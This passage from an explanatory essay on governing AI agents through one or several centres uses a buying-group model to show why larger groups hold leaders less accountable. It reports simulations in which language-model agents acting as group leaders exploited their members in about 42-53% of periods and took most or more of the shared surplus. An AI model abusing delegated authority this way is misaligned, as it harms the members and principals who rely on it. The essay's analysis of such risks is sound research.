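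None of these choices helps if the rule service is running but gives wrong answers. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the October outage, the system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours. An agent should therefore check that an answer makes sense before acting on it. For example, if a budget service reports a balance of minus nine million, it is probably broken, and the agent should treat it as down.

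### Why a large group has less hold over its leader

All these companies wanted their systems to work, but a centre can also use its authority for its own benefit. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) study this in *The Delegation Dilemma*, using a model in which agents join groups voluntarily and each group's leader makes the decisions.

Suppose 30 independent shops use agents to form buying groups. Running a group costs 1 per round, however many members it has, and the members share the cost equally. Every member except the leader also loses 0.6 per round by giving up control over its own purchases. A shop that stays alone pays the full cost of 1.

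In a group of m members, including the leader, an ordinary member's cost is 1/m + 0.6. Joining is worthwhile if this cost is at most 1, which requires m to be at least 2.5, so the smallest group worth joining has three members.

The leader can exploit a member, for example by keeping the freshest stock for its own shop. This gains the leader 0.4 per round and costs the member 0.4. Groups are fixed for five rounds at a time, and after each round there is a 99% chance that the game continues. Exploiting one member from the start of a five-round period is therefore worth

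0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) = 1.96.

An exploited member leaves at the end of the period with probability α. The leader's share of the running cost then rises from 1/m to 1/(m − 1), an increase of 1/(m(m − 1)) per round. Allowing for the chance that the game ends, the leader can expect to pay this increase for 0.99⁵ + 0.99⁶ + … = 95.1 rounds. Exploitation doesn't pay if

95.1α / (m(m − 1)) ≥ 1.96, or m(m − 1) ≤ 48.5α.

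If exploited members always leave, α is 1 and the largest accountable group has seven members. A group of seven passes because 7 × 6 = 42, but a group of eight fails because 8 × 7 = 56.

| Group size | Member's cost per round | Leader's gain from exploiting one member | Leader's loss if that member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 47.55 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 15.85 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
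| 8 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

A larger group is cheaper to join because more members share the cost. For the same reason, losing one member has little effect on the group's leader. If all 30 shops are divided into groups of three to seven, there must be at least five groups (30/7, rounded up) and at most ten (30/3).

The maximum group size depends heavily on how often members notice exploitation and leave because of it. If they notice it half the time and leave on half of those occasions, α is 0.25. Then m(m − 1) can be at most 12.1, so the largest accountable group has four members, and 30 shops need at least eight groups. Longer commitments also lower the maximum, which falls to three when groups are fixed for 20 rounds instead of five, even if exploited members always leave.

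Sometimes no group can be both large enough to be attractive and small enough to keep its leader accountable. If the loss from giving up control is 0.9 per round instead of 0.6, a group needs ten members to be attractive, but its leader is still accountable only in groups of up to seven.

The retail chain's regions can't leave head office, so α is 0 and exit gives them no protection, whatever the size of the chain. They depend on other checks, such as audits, the chain's owners and the courts. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues limit their result to exit by individual members and acknowledge that reputation, audits or legal penalties could keep larger groups accountable. The formula also assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves.

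### Thirty agents choose their leaders

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations of this game with language models as the players. Each simulation had 30 agents running GPT-6 Luna and lasted 20 periods of five rounds. Half the simulations had a centralised start, with one randomly chosen agent leading all 30. In the other half, every agent began alone and could volunteer to lead. The others could then join a randomly selected volunteer.

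Exploited members always noticed and had to leave. They could join another group or volunteer to lead one. They couldn't return to their old leader immediately, but this option had a 50% chance of reopening each later time they could choose a group. Leaders could therefore replace the members they lost, unlike the leaders in the formula.

At least two groups of three to seven members existed at the same time in 117 of the 200 periods (55 of 100 after a centralised start and 62 of 100 after a decentralised one). The researchers call groups of this size viable, whether or not their leaders behaved well. The arrangement didn't last. Agents moved to large groups to save money, leaders exploited them, members left, and new groups formed, with some groups growing to 14 members.

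After the first period, leaders exploited their members 52.9% of the time in simulations with a centralised start and 42.2% of the time in those with a decentralised start. Leaders also received 104.4% of the surplus after a centralised start and 91.9% after a decentralised one. The surplus is the total saving compared with all agents staying alone.

A share above 100% means that the other members, taken together, would have done better alone. In a group of seven, for example, all the members together save 2.4 per round. If the leader exploits nobody, it saves 0.86, or 36% of the total, mainly because it keeps control of its own decisions. If it exploits all six others, it gains 3.26, or 136%, and each of them does worse than it would have alone. After a centralised start, the other members lost overall in four of the five simulations.

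The researchers also gave the larger model, GPT-6 Sol, 1,988 of the decisions that Luna had faced as leader, with the same history and options. Sol began exploiting at least one more member in 41.8% of cases and Luna in 31.8%. In groups above the limit of seven members, the figures were 44% and 28%. The two models were about equally willing to lead, so an agent's willingness to lead revealed little about how it would use its authority.

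In their written explanations for cases where only Sol chose to exploit, Luna mostly stressed the higher costs after members left, while Sol more often expected other agents to replace them. These explanations may not show what caused the decisions. Sol also judged situations that Luna's choices had created, so the comparison doesn't show how a population led by Sol would develop.

The game was designed to reward exploitation. The prompts told every agent to maximise its own payoff, called exploitation "alternative treatment" and gave no reason to avoid it except the losses it would bring later. The results show that having several centres doesn't restrain leaders with these goals. They don't show how often an agent with ordinary instructions would abuse its position.

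Making exploitation public could help more than adding centres. In the simulations, only the leader and the exploited member knew about it, so the other members had no reason to react. If everyone could see it and all the members left together, never to be replaced, the leader's loss would rise from 1/m to 1. By the same calculation, this would deter the leader from exploiting any number of its members in groups of up to 48, compared with groups of up to seven when members leave one at a time.

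The threat to leave may not be credible if members have nowhere to go. An unexploited member of a group of 30 loses 0.63 per round and would lose 1 alone. It would be more willing to leave in protest if another group were ready to take it.

### Ostrom's case for several centres

The idea that several centres can govern better than one comes from political science. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren challenged the common view that a large city's many overlapping local governments were simply disorderly. They argued that different services suit areas of different sizes, so a single government will be too large for some and too small for others. In the retail chain, head office is the right size to manage the total budget, while a region is better placed to plan its deliveries. An association of several chains might be the right size to set food safety rules.

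Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries. It argued against the assumption that such resources must belong either to the state or to private owners. In the arrangements that lasted, users could usually help change the rules, monitors answered to the users, and penalties began small. Larger systems had several layers, with small groups handling local matters within bigger groups.

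For agents, this suggests dividing authority by subject and scale. Each region could write delivery rules that fit its own roads, and other regions could copy the ones that worked. A mistaken delivery rule would then affect one region instead of 20. When organisations share no authority, some form of polycentric governance may be the only option.

Another reason, according to Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, is that a leader's incentives change as its group grows. They cite an experiment by Chávez and colleagues with Chilean fishers that points to the importance of monitoring. When monitoring was cheap, the fishers often formed one group that included everyone. Without monitoring, they formed many more, much smaller groups.

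But having multiple centres doesn't by itself provide the safeguards Elinor Ostrom found. The simulated members could not vote on rules, audit the accounts or impose a small penalty. Their only remedy was to leave a leader, which failed whenever the leader could recruit someone else.

### What several centres cost

In the buying-group model, duplicated work adds 0.4 to the total cost for each additional group. With q groups, the 30 shops pay q in running costs, and the 30 − q members who don't lead each lose 0.6, for a total of 18 + 0.4q.

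| Arrangement | Total cost per round | Saving compared with staying alone |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 shops alone | 30.0 | None |
| One group | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| Five groups | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Ten groups | 22.0 | 8.0 |

Five groups therefore keep 86% of the saving that one group could achieve. Accountable leaders cost the shops an extra 1.6 per round, but the simulations suggest that the shops might still be exploited.

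Duplicated work can also do harm, because several centres that correct the same warehouse shortage can overshoot just as several agents can.

Rules from different centres may conflict. Suppose a regional centre requires lorries to leave before 6:00 to avoid traffic, while the warehouse's centre bans loading before 7:00 because of noise. The northern agent can't obey both unless the lorry is loaded the night before. Someone has to decide which rule takes precedence. With ten centres, there are 45 pairs of rulebooks to check for conflicts.

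The freedom to change centres can also weaken good rules. If one centre responsibly limits each member to 350 crates so that the shared warehouse doesn't run out, it may lose members to a centre with no limit. A rule that protects a resource shared by all the groups has to apply to all of them, which requires some common authority above the centres.

Several centres also provide less protection if they run the same model, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish having many centres from having centres that behave differently, but their simulations don't measure how often leaders with the same model err together.

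In an example from conventional automation, a Google data centre in the United Kingdom lost power in October 2026 while one of its two supply lines was disconnected for repairs. According to Google Cloud, a main and a standby controller were supposed to start the emergency generators, but both ran the same logic and used the same sensors, which detected voltage on the disconnected line. Neither started the generators, and the batteries ran out.

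Work from the failed site then moved to two neighbouring sites and overloaded them, so the disruption spread across the region and lasted just over six hours. Backup centres need spare capacity as well as different software. If five centres each run at 90% of capacity and one fails, the other four have to run at 112.5%. They can absorb its work only if all five normally run at 80% or less.
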